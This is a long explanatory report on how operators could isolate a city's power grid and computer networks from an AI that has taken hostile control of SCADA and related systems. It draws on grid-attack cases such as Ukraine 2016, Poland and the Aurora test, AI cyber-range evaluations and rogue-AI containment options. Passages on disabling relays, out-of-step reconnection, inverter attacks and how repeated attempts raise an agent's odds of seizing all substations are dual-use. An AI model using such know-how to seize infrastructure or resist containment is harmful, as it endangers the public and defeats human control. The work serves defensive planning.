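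Published counts of the people affected by the 2016 outage differ, so the safest figure to use is the power lost in megawatts. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues give about 225,000 customers, but that is almost certainly the figure for the 2015 attack. Tucker (2016), in *UKRAINIAN POWER COMPANY “99% CERTAIN” BLACKOUT RESULT OF CYBER ATTACK*, put the 2016 outage at 100,000 to 200,000 people and used "more than 225,000" for the year before. Ukrenergo's report gave megawatts rather than customers. Its acting head told Reuters that the loss of about 200 megawatts equalled a fifth of the capital's night-time consumption, according to UNIAN's *Ukraine probes suspected cyberattack on Kyiv power grid*. Later accounts often change this to a fifth of Kyiv's residents, which isn't quite the same.

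In 2017 Dragos could not confirm that the malware had a component for disabling the protection relays, but it later concluded that the attackers had tried to disable them and failed. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes the likely plan, as reconstructed by Dragos researcher Joe Slowik. The attackers would black out the substation, disable its relays and wait for staff to restore the power. Current would then return to equipment with no protection against overload, and the damage might take months to repair. Errors in the attackers' code prevented this, and the malware also reached fewer control systems than they had intended. Slowik is not certain that the plan would have worked even without these problems, because substations have other safeguards.

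If Slowik is right about the aim, the attackers were relying on the staff to restore power quickly by hand. A crew whose switching systems are under hostile control should therefore test the relays before closing a breaker as well as before opening one, and should expect restoration to take longer than the hour or so that Kyiv needed. UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024) reports on researchers who ran the malware against a simulated grid. They expect later attackers to target the devices inside substations directly and make them falsely show operators that everything is normal.

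### Opening the tie lines one after another

Crews at six substations cannot open six lines at exactly the same instant. Each time one opens, the others take up its flow.

Suppose the city imports 600 megawatts on a winter evening over six lines, each carrying 100 and able to carry 150 safely. After the first line opens, the other five carry 120 each. After the second, the remaining four carry 150 each, which is their limit. When the third crew opens its breaker, the last three lines have to carry 200 each. They heat up and sag, and one may touch a tree or be tripped by its own protection. The other two would probably follow. The city would then lose all its imports at a moment nobody had chosen, with a shortfall of 60%, far more than the 25% for which planners design load shedding. Real lines do not share the flow equally, so a line could overload even earlier.

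Planners would therefore bring the flow across the boundary close to zero before ordering crews to open anything. They can raise the output of power stations inside the city, ask large users to cut back, or disconnect some feeders in advance. These steps can safely take minutes or hours, because the outside grid covers any mismatch until the last line opens, and the frequency starts to fall only then. The coordinator should therefore hold the last crew until the flow on its line is small, and then give the order by radio or telephone.

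A net flow of zero is not always enough to separate the city safely, because power from elsewhere may enter on one line and leave on another. Opening those lines pushes that power onto routes outside the city. Someone has to check the flow on each line and confirm with the neighbouring operator that the outside grid can carry the extra power. If the control-room display is suspect, the crews can read the local meters and report the size and direction of each flow, and the coordinator can add them up on paper.

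The power stations also have to stop following the EMS, since an AI may be controlling it. The EMS normally sends many of them new output targets through automatic generation control. NERC's 2012 study advises plant staff who lose these signals to switch to manual control, hold their output and try to reach the system operator. Staff who suspect hostile control could do the same while the signals are still arriving.

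Researchers at UC Santa Cruz found that opening every breaker in an area at once does less harm to the wider grid than one might expect, because it removes generation and demand together. Disconnecting much more of one than the other is more dangerous. The same applies when operators deliberately isolate a city. The people outside the boundary also have to balance their own grid, and they will be short of power if the city was exporting it.

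### If officials accept a blackout

The task is much simpler if officials allow the city to lose power. Nobody has to match generation to demand, check the load-shedding relays or find a power station that can hold the frequency. Crews can first disconnect customers and shut down the local generators until the tie lines carry little current, then open the lines in whatever order they reach them. The outside grid still has to adjust, but its operators can plan for that.

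A blackout does serious harm, and the harm grows with time. Hospitals, water pumps and telephone sites switch to backup power or stop. Restarting is slow because most large power stations need outside electricity to start. The city would depend on the few that can start alone, or on reconnecting to the grid that officials had just decided to leave. A blackout is therefore a reasonable choice for a small area and a short time. For a large region that has to stay separate for days, preparing a balanced island is probably worth the work.

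Even then, officials should not assume that a dark city contains no running generators. Some sites will keep going on their own supply.

### Why small islands are hard to run

NERC's 2012 study warns that an area with little generation and demand has less inertia than a large grid, swings further in frequency and collapses more easily. By the formula, if a crew reconnects 50 megawatts of customers to a grid with 500,000 MVA of generators, the frequency barely changes. On an island with 200 MVA and the same inertia constant of 4 seconds, it starts falling at nearly 1.9 Hz per second, as fast as in the example city with a 25% shortfall. Operators have to know the largest block of customers the island can accept, and the study recommends working out rules of thumb for this in advance.

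Someone also has to hold the frequency steady from minute to minute. On a large grid, many governors share this work. On an island, the study recommends putting at least one generator into isochronous mode, in which it changes its output as much as needed to return the frequency to its set value. Planners have to know in advance which generators can do this. Operators may also have to hold wind and solar output below what the weather allows and keep large furnaces and motors off. Computers and other sensitive equipment can disconnect during a swing and come back without warning when conditions improve, which upsets the balance again.

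The study advises operators to pick up the first customers on a new island using feeders under SCADA control, because there may not be time for local manual switching. Operators can't do this if a hostile AI controls SCADA. Crews could instead wait at the feeder breakers and switch small blocks of load on instruction by radio, but this takes more people and gives the operator fewer chances to correct a mistake. This is also a good reason to keep as many customers connected as possible during the separation, since every feeder that is disconnected has to be reconnected by hand.

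Load shedding can itself cause trouble if it happens in the wrong place. According to the study, relays in the western United States disconnected customers on the side sending power in July 1996, which overloaded several tie lines. In New York in 1977, load shedding raised the voltage, and protective devices then tripped several generators. For an improvised island, engineers would have to check which feeders the relays will drop as well as how many.

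### Reconnecting at the wrong moment

An island does not stay in step with the grid outside it. If the island runs at 59.9 Hz and the grid at 60, they drift apart by a full cycle every 10 seconds. Before anyone closes a tie line, the voltage, frequency and position in the cycle must match closely on both sides. Otherwise the larger grid abruptly forces the island's generators into step.

Idaho National Laboratory demonstrated the effect in the Aurora test of March 2007. According to GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015), the test used a 3.8 MVA diesel generator without the check that normally prevents a breaker from closing out of step. The breaker opened and closed several times at the wrong moments. A video of the test shows the machine jolting and small pieces of its coupling flying off. EPRI, the US electric industry's research institute,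 attributes the damage to repeated mechanical stress.

The test shows that switching alone can break a generator. It is less certain how far this applies to large power stations or a whole grid, because the test used one diesel generator with a safeguard missing. SEL, which makes protection relays, questioned whether the demonstration was valid and wrote that CNN, which broke the story, had sensationalised the risk.

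A remote command that closes one tie line after separation would undo the crews' work, and it could also join two systems that are out of step and damage generators that the island needs. This risk is a strong argument for the padlocked disconnect switch beside each tie-line breaker.

### Power sources inside the boundary

Solar panels and batteries feed the grid through inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current. Owners and manufacturers often manage inverters over the internet, through services that the utility does not run. An AI that controlled such a service could raise or cut the output of thousands of small sources inside the city, even after operators had opened every tie line and cut the substations' data links.

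*Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (2025) uses the single-mass model to estimate how soon an attack on smart inverters would trigger automatic disconnections in Australia's grid. The grid normally runs at 50 Hz. Load shedding starts when the frequency falls to 48.75 Hz, and generators start to disconnect when it rises to 52 Hz. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025), on attacks through many remotely managed devices in the Nordic countries, notes that inertia is falling as renewable sources replace spinning generators. An island with a lot of solar power therefore has less time to respond to the same disturbance.

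Inverters can also help an island. Denholm and colleagues note that inverters can respond to a change in frequency many times faster than mechanical governors, and that newer "grid-forming" designs can do more to keep a grid stable. *Impact Assessment of Cyberattacks in Inverter-Based Microgrids* (2025) simulated a small grid with 70% of its generation from inverters. It dipped further on separation than a grid with more spinning machines, but stayed within acceptable limits. Repeatedly opening and closing its connection made the spikes at reconnection grow. Who controls the inverters matters for isolation. If nobody trusted does, crews can open the breaker of the feeder they are on. Most household inverters then shut down because they need a live grid to follow, although a home battery with a backup mode can keep its own building running. The customers on the feeder also lose their grid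 supply.

Data centers are a much larger case. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lowered the voltage for less than a tenth of a second, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-center demand left the grid. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centers' own controls had moved the load to backup supply and that no utility equipment had disconnected any of it.

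The review explains that a data center's uninterruptible power supply switches to batteries at once, and these last long enough for a backup generator to start. Some sites use a heavy flywheel and a diesel engine instead. Many sites also count voltage disturbances, and after about three in a minute they stay on backup until somebody switches them back by hand. That is mainly why about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours. Owners buy this equipment to keep their computers running when grid power fails, so the computers may also keep running after a utility opens the breakers that feed the data center.

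The same behaviour can cause an island to collapse. In July 2024 the frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz because the grid was so large. If 300 megawatts of data centers disconnected in the example city just after separation, the frequency would start to rise at more than 2 Hz per second, and generators might begin to trip within a second. In the larger Virginia event of July 2026, according to PJM, the loss of the first 2,970 megawatts of load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM took nine minutes to bring the balance of supply and demand back within its limit, which is longer than a small island would have.

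Planners could avoid the surprise by asking data centers to move to backup before the tie lines open, which would also reduce the city's imports. US rules may eventually make sudden departures rarer. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for such loads by the end of 2026, and PJM expects requirements in 2027 for them to stay connected through brief disturbances. Neither step would let a utility stop a data center that has its own generators and fuel. Somebody would have to shut down the site's backup supply or cut the data links connecting its computers to the outside.

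## Disconnecting computer networks

To cut the data links to a substation or data center, an engineer can unplug a cable or, more often, change a setting in the network equipment from a desk. Both stop the traffic, but the second works only while the owner still controls the equipment. If an AI may control it, how useful a cut is depends on who could reverse it and from where.

### Ways to make the cut

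The most detailed public advice on disconnecting networks is the *CI Fortify* guide to isolating vital systems. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), published it in July 2026 with agencies in the United States, Britain and Canada. ASD prefers physical separation, in which two networks share no active equipment such as switches, routers or servers. If networks share equipment, only its settings keep them apart, and someone may be able to change those settings remotely.

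The table runs from the method that relies least on software to the one that relies on it most.

| Method | How it works | Who could reverse it, and from where |
|---|---|---|
| Unplugging or switching off | No signal can pass | Someone at the site; if the device is only switched off, also anyone who controls a remotely managed power supply |
| Dedicated fibre | Vital systems have their own fibres, with their own equipment at each end | Someone on site who connects a device that also belongs to another network |
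| Data diode | The hardware can send signals in one direction only | Someone on site who bypasses or replaces it |
| Encryption over a carrier's line | A device at each end scrambles everything that passes between them | Anyone who holds the keys or manages either device |
| Firewall rules | A computer between two networks blocks traffic that its rules don't allow | Anyone who can log in to the firewall, often from a distant office |
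| Virtual LANs | Switches label traffic and keep the labels apart on shared cables | Anyone who can change the settings of a switch that carries both |
| SDN rules | A central controller tells every switch what to forward | Anyone who holds the controller, for all the switches at once |

Unplugging the cable is the most reliable way to disconnect a network, as long as there is no other path. Many sites have a second fibre, a backup radio link or a cellular modem that a vendor uses for maintenance, and traffic can move to any that is still connected. ASD therefore tells operators to record every connection in advance, including mobile, satellite and Wi-Fi links. Unplugging a device's network cable is usually better than switching the device off, because a device without power can't do its normal job, and some equipment can be turned back on by a command from the network.

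Dedicated fibre has to be in place before the emergency. A utility that owns cables across its whole territory can reserve either a pair of fibres for vital systems or a wavelength, one of several colours of light carried in the same fibre. ASD accepts either. An AI in the office network can then reach the substations only through a device connected to both networks.

A data diode typically has a light transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, with nothing that could send a signal back. A utility can use one to let readings out of a substation while blocking commands from getting in. The one-way link doesn't depend on software, but the rest of the installation does. Most network protocols require replies, so programs on each side have to imitate them, and ASD warns that a badly installed diode can drop these exchanges and disrupt operations. The right direction for the diode depends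 on where the AI is. If the AI is already inside the substation, an outward diode still lets it send stolen data or false readings to the control room.

Many utilities rent lines from telephone companies, and ASD tells them to treat every such service as "untrusted and potentially hostile". If the traffic is encrypted, an AI in the carrier's network could still block or delay it, but could not read it or forge a command. ASD wants utilities to use a dedicated encryption device at each end, rather than the encryption built into field equipment, and to ensure that the device cannot be managed from the carrier's side. Encryption does not help if the AI is in the control room's own systems, because the encrypted link would carry the AI's commands too.

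Virtual LANs and SDN rules exist only as settings. ASD classes them as administrative controls, along with the access lists that routers use to filter traffic much as firewalls do. It rates such controls "minimally effective" for keeping vital systems apart from others and accepts them only as a stopgap. They may still be useful in the first minutes. If engineers have good reason to trust a firewall, they can use it to block a link while somebody drives out to unplug that link.

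### How a software-defined network behaves

In a conventional network, each router works out where to send traffic by exchanging messages with its neighbours. In a software-defined network (SDN), a central controller decides this. An engineer gives the controller a policy, for example that the control room may exchange data with six substations but the office network may not. The controller uses its map of the switches and the cables between them to turn the policy into short rules for each switch. Each rule consists of a pattern to match and an action to take, such as sending anything addressed to a certain gateway out through port 4.

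The controller sends the rules over the management network, and each switch stores them in a table. When a packet (a small block of data) arrives, the switch looks for a matching rule and carries out that rule's action. If no rule matches, the switch either drops the packet or sends a query to the controller, which can reply with a new rule.

Switches can therefore keep working for a while after they lose the controller. OpenFlow, an early and influential standard for the messages between controllers and switches, allows two responses to this loss. In "fail secure" mode, the switch keeps its rules and drops anything it would have sent to the controller. Rules with a time limit still expire, so parts of the network may gradually stop carrying traffic. In "fail standalone" mode, the switch forwards traffic like a conventional one. This causes less disruption for users, but it may reconnect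 networks that only the controller's rules had kept apart.

Engineers need to know which mode each switch uses before they disconnect a controller. Some SDN systems for substations avoid the problem because engineers load every permitted path in advance, set the paths never to expire, and can then remove the controller.

A hostile controller is harder to deal with because its rules are valid and the switches follow them. It could open a path between two isolated networks, copy traffic to another destination or drop the readings that operators rely on, while its own screen shows everything as normal. Unplugging it prevents new rules, but a switch in fail-secure mode keeps the hostile ones. Somebody then has to connect a laptop directly to each switch, erase its rule table and load a trusted configuration from an offline copy. If the switch itself is compromised, it might also misreport its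 table, so the crew would do better to pull the cables.

The Australian Signals Directorate is concerned that an attacker could exploit the software layer between the policy an engineer sets and the settings on each device. It concludes that software-defined networks and similar automation provide only logical separation, without the assurance of physical separation. This seems right for a network under hostile control, since one false entry in a controller can change every switch it manages.

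### Three outages that locked engineers out

Engineers who lose access to a network may also lose the tools for repairing it if those tools run over the same network. This happened by accident at three large companies between 2021 and 2023.

On 4 October 2021, Facebook accidentally disconnected its data centers from one another and from the internet. The company's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the failure to the system that manages the capacity of its backbone, the long-distance network between its data centers. During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure that capacity instead took down all the connections, and a bug in an internal audit system let the command through, as Engadget reported. Facebook's name servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, then withdrew the routes to themselves. The servers were still running,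 but nobody outside Facebook's network could reach them, according to BTW Media.

The Facebook outage lasted about six hours. Engineers had lost their usual remote access and many of their internal tools, so some of them had to travel to the data centers. Security measures delayed their entry, and the equipment inside was hard to modify even with physical access.

The Canadian operator Rogers lost its national network on 8 July 2022, and more than 12 million customers lost service. The outage lasted 26 hours, from 4:58 a.m. until 7:00 a.m. the next day. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, found that staff had deleted a filter while tidying up router settings. Without the filter, a flood of routing information overwhelmed the core routers, which crashed within minutes.

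Rogers ran its management network over the same core, so remote staff could no longer log in to the routers. The company had to send people to remote sites to reach the routers in person. It also had to give staff SIM cards from rival carriers because their own phones had failed. Engineers had no error logs at first and had made several other changes that night, so they could not tell which change to undo. They took about 14 hours to find the cause, more than half the length of the outage.

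At 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023, the Australian operator Optus lost its internet, mobile and fixed-line services. Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage* describes how a surge of routing information arrived after a software upgrade at an exchange run by Singtel, Optus's parent company. About 90 routers reached a preset safety limit and disconnected themselves. Optus's chief executive at the time told senators that its engineers had not known about this safeguard. The company had plenty of spare routes, but they failed together because their routers had the same limit.

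Staff had to restart about 100 devices at 14 locations, and Optus said later that month that it had sent people to some sites to do this by hand. The restart began only at 10:30 a.m., more than six hours into the outage. Home internet service started to return eight minutes later, so diagnosis probably caused much of the delay. Optus declared the outage over at 4 p.m., about 12 hours after it began.

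None of these companies faced an intruder, but two of them could not be sure of that at first. An hour after the Rogers outage began, the company's technology chief warned rival carriers about possible cyberattacks. Optus did not say until 10:20 that it was confident it had not been attacked. Engineers facing an AI would have the same doubt and might have to treat even genuine error logs as suspect.

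In all three cases, the network failed much faster than people could reach the equipment. A utility that plans to disconnect a network deliberately should therefore station people at the equipment beforehand, with keys, passwords and printed configurations.

The usual remedy is a management network that does not depend on the main one. Rogers built one after the outage and bought backup connections from other carriers. An Australian government review recommended that network operators be able to reach their management tools remotely when the core fails, and the government agreed in April 2024. These measures protect well against accidents, but an AI could also use any extra remote path. ASD recommends a physically separate management network that staff can reach only from secured workstations on the trusted side. Across a wide territory, even that network may have to run over an encrypted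 carrier line.

A partial shutdown can do harm that a complete one would not. In the Rogers and Optus outages, some radio masts stayed on after the core network had failed. Some phones stayed connected to those masts instead of looking for another carrier, so their owners could not make emergency calls. Optus eventually reported at least 2,697 failed calls to Australia's emergency number.

### The CI Fortify plan

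CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guide on 28 July 2026 and named the FBI among its partners. New Zealand issued it a day later as NCSC-NZ's *Advice for isolating vital systems* (2026). The guide is about human attackers, both states and criminals, and does not deal with AI. Its six steps would apply in much the same way:

1. Identify the vital systems, meaning the smallest set that can still deliver the essential service.
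2. Identify the critical customers, such as military sites and emergency services, and set a target for what they must receive, for example in megawatts.
3. Group systems that are equally important and equally exposed to attack.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including vendors' remote access, cloud services and links to other utilities, and record who owns each one.
5. Build the separation and the isolation points, so that staff have a definite place to make each cut.
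6. Write an isolation plan and test it.

The plan should have stages, so that a utility can give up its less important connections first. In the guide's example, a fictitious transmission company first stops remote workers from reaching its operational technology (OT), then stops on-site staff from reaching it over the network. Next it cuts all links between OT and other systems, followed by the less important links to other operators' OT. At the last stage it isolates its OT completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage, and it must be able to carry out the last one.

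ASD recommends testing all vital systems together, because a test of one may miss something it needs from another. Operators should also keep a secure paper copy of the plan so they can read it when the network is down, although an AI may already have read the electronic version. After the cut, staff should keep checking that no traffic crosses the boundary, since a forgotten route or a new cable could reconnect the networks.

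The graduated plan has two weaknesses against a hostile AI. Its early stages take time and are visible to anyone already inside the network, so an AI could act before the last cut. The location of the boundary is also a problem, because the guide's example puts SCADA, the energy management system and the substation controls all on the protected side. If the AI already holds SCADA, completely isolating that area leaves it connected to every substation. A large AI model might not be able to run on the utility's own computers, but programs it had left there could keep running without it. In the control-room case, the important cut is between the control room and the substations. The guide also recommends isolation points inside critical networks to contain an attack that has already got in.

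In its October 2025 *CI Fortify* guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate set Australian operators a target of keeping essential services running for three months without any connection to the internet or other networks. It also asked them to be able to rebuild their vital systems completely from tested offline backups. A rebuild is necessary if the intruder acted before the network was disconnected or left something behind to act afterward, as in the device case.

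CISA launched its own version on 5 May 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, it asks operators to prepare for weeks or months of isolation, assuming that they can't trust telephone companies, internet providers or vendors, and that intruders already have a foothold in the OT network. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that the initiative is not binding, though regulators and courts may use it as a benchmark.

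Duncan Greatwood, head of the security company Xage, objected that isolation is not enough if an operator lacks control inside its own network. His company sells that kind of control, but the point is sound, and both agencies pair isolation with recovery for much the same reason.

These targets don't show that any utility can meet them. ASD expects that operators may struggle at first to isolate their vital systems completely. It also says that full physical isolation of each site may be impractical for operators that are spread over a wide area or depend on internet services. The web version of the guide, Australian Signals Directorate (2026), gives these "distributed" operators different measures, which are dedicated fibre or wavelengths where possible and strong encryption elsewhere. Most power grids are distributed in this sense, and those that rely on carrier lines would still lose contact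 with their substations if the carrier failed.

### Cutting off a country, or the whole internet

Disconnecting networks becomes far harder if an AI has spread beyond one organisation. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The first was to destroy electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space. Vermeer found the effect on equipment inside buildings highly uncertain, and warned that other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike. The second was to release specialised AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computers or remove it from them. This idea remains speculative. The third was to shut down the internet.

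Vermeer considered three ways of disconnecting computer networks. The first uses routing, in which networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems would likely detect the change and trigger automatic countermeasures. If only the American companies withdrew their routes, the United States might be separated from the rest of the world, but even that would require compelling all of them to act at once.

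The second way is to shut down the root servers at the top of the internet's naming system. Twelve organisations run them, and nine have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this may be more feasible. But it would be slow and easy to get around. Other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses without looking up names.

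The third option is physical disconnection. More than 1,000 exchange points join networks, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 submarine cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. A full disconnection would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous international agreement. Satellites and private links between companies would still carry some data. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from the world's computers without using the internet to coordinate.

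Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting the power to data centers, but thinks they are likely to be critical parts of any overall strategy. Vermeer's pessimism about a global shutdown therefore doesn't extend to a single utility. Gruetzemacher distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, Gruetzemacher calls for immediate investment to restrict what an AI can attack. Building physically separate networks for power grids would be one such investment.

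### One utility on its own

A single utility has several advantages over a government trying to shut down the internet. It knows where its substations are, whereas Colgan and colleagues list physically locating a rogue AI as an obstacle to cutting its power. It owns much of the equipment, employs people with keys to the buildings and needs no foreign consent. In the example city, crews would have to cut the outside links at the six tie-line substations and the control center. That may be a few dozen cables and radios, if the drawings are accurate.

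Staying disconnected is harder than disconnecting. ASD expects that staff will have to carry out by hand any automated process that crosses the boundary. For a grid operator, that can include exchanging schedules with neighbouring grids and sending output targets to power stations that other companies own. Vendors can no longer log in to diagnose faults, and if the cut is between the control room and the substations, operators also lose remote readings.

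Disconnecting OT may cause unexpected failures because it often depends on services that run elsewhere in the company, such as the servers that check passwords, translate names into addresses or synchronize clocks. Without local copies of these services, staff may be unable to log in to a working machine. Shared storage and backup systems can cause similar trouble. ASD wants operators to find and remove these dependencies before an emergency, and to make sure that nobody can control the backup power supplies from a less trusted network.

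Isolation also becomes riskier the longer it lasts. The disconnected computers miss security updates, and outside specialists can monitor them less closely. Staff still have to move some files across the gap, usually on USB sticks or other portable media. They first scan these for malware on a separate machine, but that machine may also be missing updates, so a stick could still bring in the kind of malware the disconnection was meant to keep out.

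## How much of the control system one AI could hold at once

A tie line stops carrying power when a breaker opens at either end. If an AI controlled the switching software of only one utility, the neighbouring utilities could probably open the breakers at the far ends of the example city's six lines from their own control rooms. Hand switching matters most if the AI also controls the neighbours' systems, or the relays and controllers at both ends, which is more of a grid than any attacker has ever controlled.

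### What a catastrophic attack would require

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that for an AI-enabled attack to cause $100 billion in economic damage, around 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. A rough comparison with the 2015 attack in Ukraine gives a similar figure. That attack cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or some 56,000 customer-days. A hundred million people losing power for a week comes to 700 million person-days, which is about 12,000 times as many if each customer counts as one person.

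The study considers two ways attackers could do this. They could physically damage critical equipment, or they could trigger a cascading blackout, in which each failure overloads something else, and then stop operators from restoring power. GovAI found no single missing technical skill that holds attackers back. The limit appears to be operational, because attackers would have to combine many capabilities against dozens to hundreds of targets. The most capable states may already be able to do it, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside open conflict.

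GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions specific to the grid, because an AI that could help less skilled attackers carry it out would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. Attacks that cause $10 billion in damage look qualitatively easier and may be more useful as warning thresholds. At about $140 per person per day, the same rate as in the $100 billion scenario, a $10 billion attack would leave 10 million people, roughly the population of a very large city and its suburbs, without power for a week. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers smaller attacks. Its targets include a regional distribution company with about 500,000 customers, and one scenario leaves about 1 million customers without power.

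Both studies are about people who use AI to do damage. An AI that had taken control by itself could hold hundreds of substations without switching any of them off, and people would still have to isolate them by hand. The extent of the AI's access therefore matters more for isolation than the size of any blackout. Fear of retaliation may also deter an AI less than it deters a state, because an AI has no territory to strike, although it does need data centers and electricity.

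### How far human attackers have got

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a large combined heat and power plant, and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber response teams, attributes the attacks to a single actor whose aim was purely destructive.

The attackers targeted the substation that connects each farm to the grid. They disabled the remote terminal units, the controllers that pass readings and commands between the site and the distribution company. They also disabled the converters that connect older equipment to the data network, some of the local display computers and, in two cases, protection relays. The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating and the Polish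 grid stayed stable. According to CERT Polska, the attackers' access put generation at risk, but even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid at the time.

The large heat plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, had security software that blocked the program the attackers sent to destroy its data. Intruders had been active in the plant's network as early as March 2025, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the same actor was responsible throughout. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) disclosed an attack on a second, smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. There the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. The operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and customers kept their heat.

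Other attackers have since had similar success against single sites. Hackers linked to Iran shut down a relatively small British power station for four days in July 2026 without affecting national supply, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Brussels Times' *Iranian hackers shut down British power plant* (2026). Around the same time, attacks on water treatment facilities in 12 US states caused flooding and pressure problems. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group, which US agencies also believe to be linked to Iran, that has tampered with industrial controllers at American government, water and energy sites since at least March. The group falsified data on operators' displays, which is hostile control rather than lost control.

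None of these attacks took over a whole region's transmission system. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported in March that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, although a senior energy official warned that the threat was escalating.

### Many owners and many kinds of equipment

Knake counted 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations in the United States, and their number and variety are an obstacle to an attacker. Utilities buy from different makers, install equipment in different decades and configure it differently, so an attack that works at one substation may fail at the next. In Poland, the attackers could not get into display computers that were configured differently from the others, and those computers survived. The farms' links to the distribution companies also carried only a narrow range of messages, and CERT Polska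 considers that this made it harder to get into a distribution company's network through a farm.

But the 30 Polish farms were much more alike than separate sites should be. Most had remote terminal units from the same maker, and all had converters from the same product family. The attackers appear to have automated at least part of the work, so they probably carried out much of the attack by repeating one job 30 times. They reached the second heat plant through a private mobile-data network, which companies use to connect scattered equipment. CERT Polska had never seen attackers use this route before. It found that the same weakness was common in other Polish organisations' networks, and it believes the problem is widespread abroad.

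Diversity may also protect less well against an AI than against people. A human team needs someone who understands each make of controller and each industrial process, and Help Net Security's article treats this know-how as the main barrier to wrecking a plant. One AI model can draw on the manuals for many makes at once. The article also reports that the security company Kaspersky believes industrial firms are asking public AI models about their OT problems, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the knowledge that accumulates there.

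Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a US research laboratory, is more optimistic about the trend toward small, scattered power sources. It argues that solar panels, batteries and their control systems greatly increase the number of targets an adversary must disrupt to cause a blackout. This is true if the adversary has to attack them one by one, but the laboratory also notes that companies called aggregators now control many of these sources together, with increasing help from AI, so an intruder might need to break into only one company.

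### Tests on simulated control systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack in several stages. One range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and the best single run completed three.

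Progress was fast after that. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the office-computer part of the range, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A later version was the first model to complete the whole range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

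Newer models have not all matched it. The system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety document that Anthropic published in July 2026, includes AISI's results for that model. Opus 5 reached three of the range's five goals at best, and Mythos 5 had not completed the range either. AISI drew no strong conclusion about what Opus 5 could do to operational technology. A real utility should be harder to attack, because nobody was defending the simulated networks or responding to alarms, and the testers gave the model a starting point and an objective. But AISI thinks a larger computing budget would probably have improved the results.

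In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the cyber capability level it calls "Critical". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

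In mid-2026 AISI estimated that the best models anyone can download trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. The developer of a downloadable model can't monitor or stop a copy that runs on someone else's computers.

### Whether many agents would remove the limit

GovAI found that attackers lack the capacity to coordinate. Large numbers of AI agents could supply that capacity, though this is an inference beyond GovAI's finding. An AI could assign one copy of itself to each substation, and the copies could immediately share what they learned. They would not need to be recruited or to work in shifts.

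The reliability of AI systems is less certain. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of tests on realistic networks, found that leading systems could break in and extend their access. But they performed inconsistently from run to run, and often failed at long chains of steps after the break-in, fell for decoys and left warning signs. Another benchmark, CyScenarioBench, measures how well a model coordinates the stages of an operation and recovers from errors. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 completed 47% of a nine-challenge subset, compared with 33.7% for Opus 5 and 24.4% for the older Opus 4.8.

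Repeated attempts could greatly increase an agent's chance of taking over several substations. Suppose an agent has a 3 in 10 chance of taking over a substation, the same as the best result on Cooling Tower. If it attacks each of the city's six tie-line substations once, its chance of taking all six is 0.3^6, or about 1 in 1,400. If it can try ten times at each, its chance of taking any one substation is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, and its chance of taking all six is about 84%.

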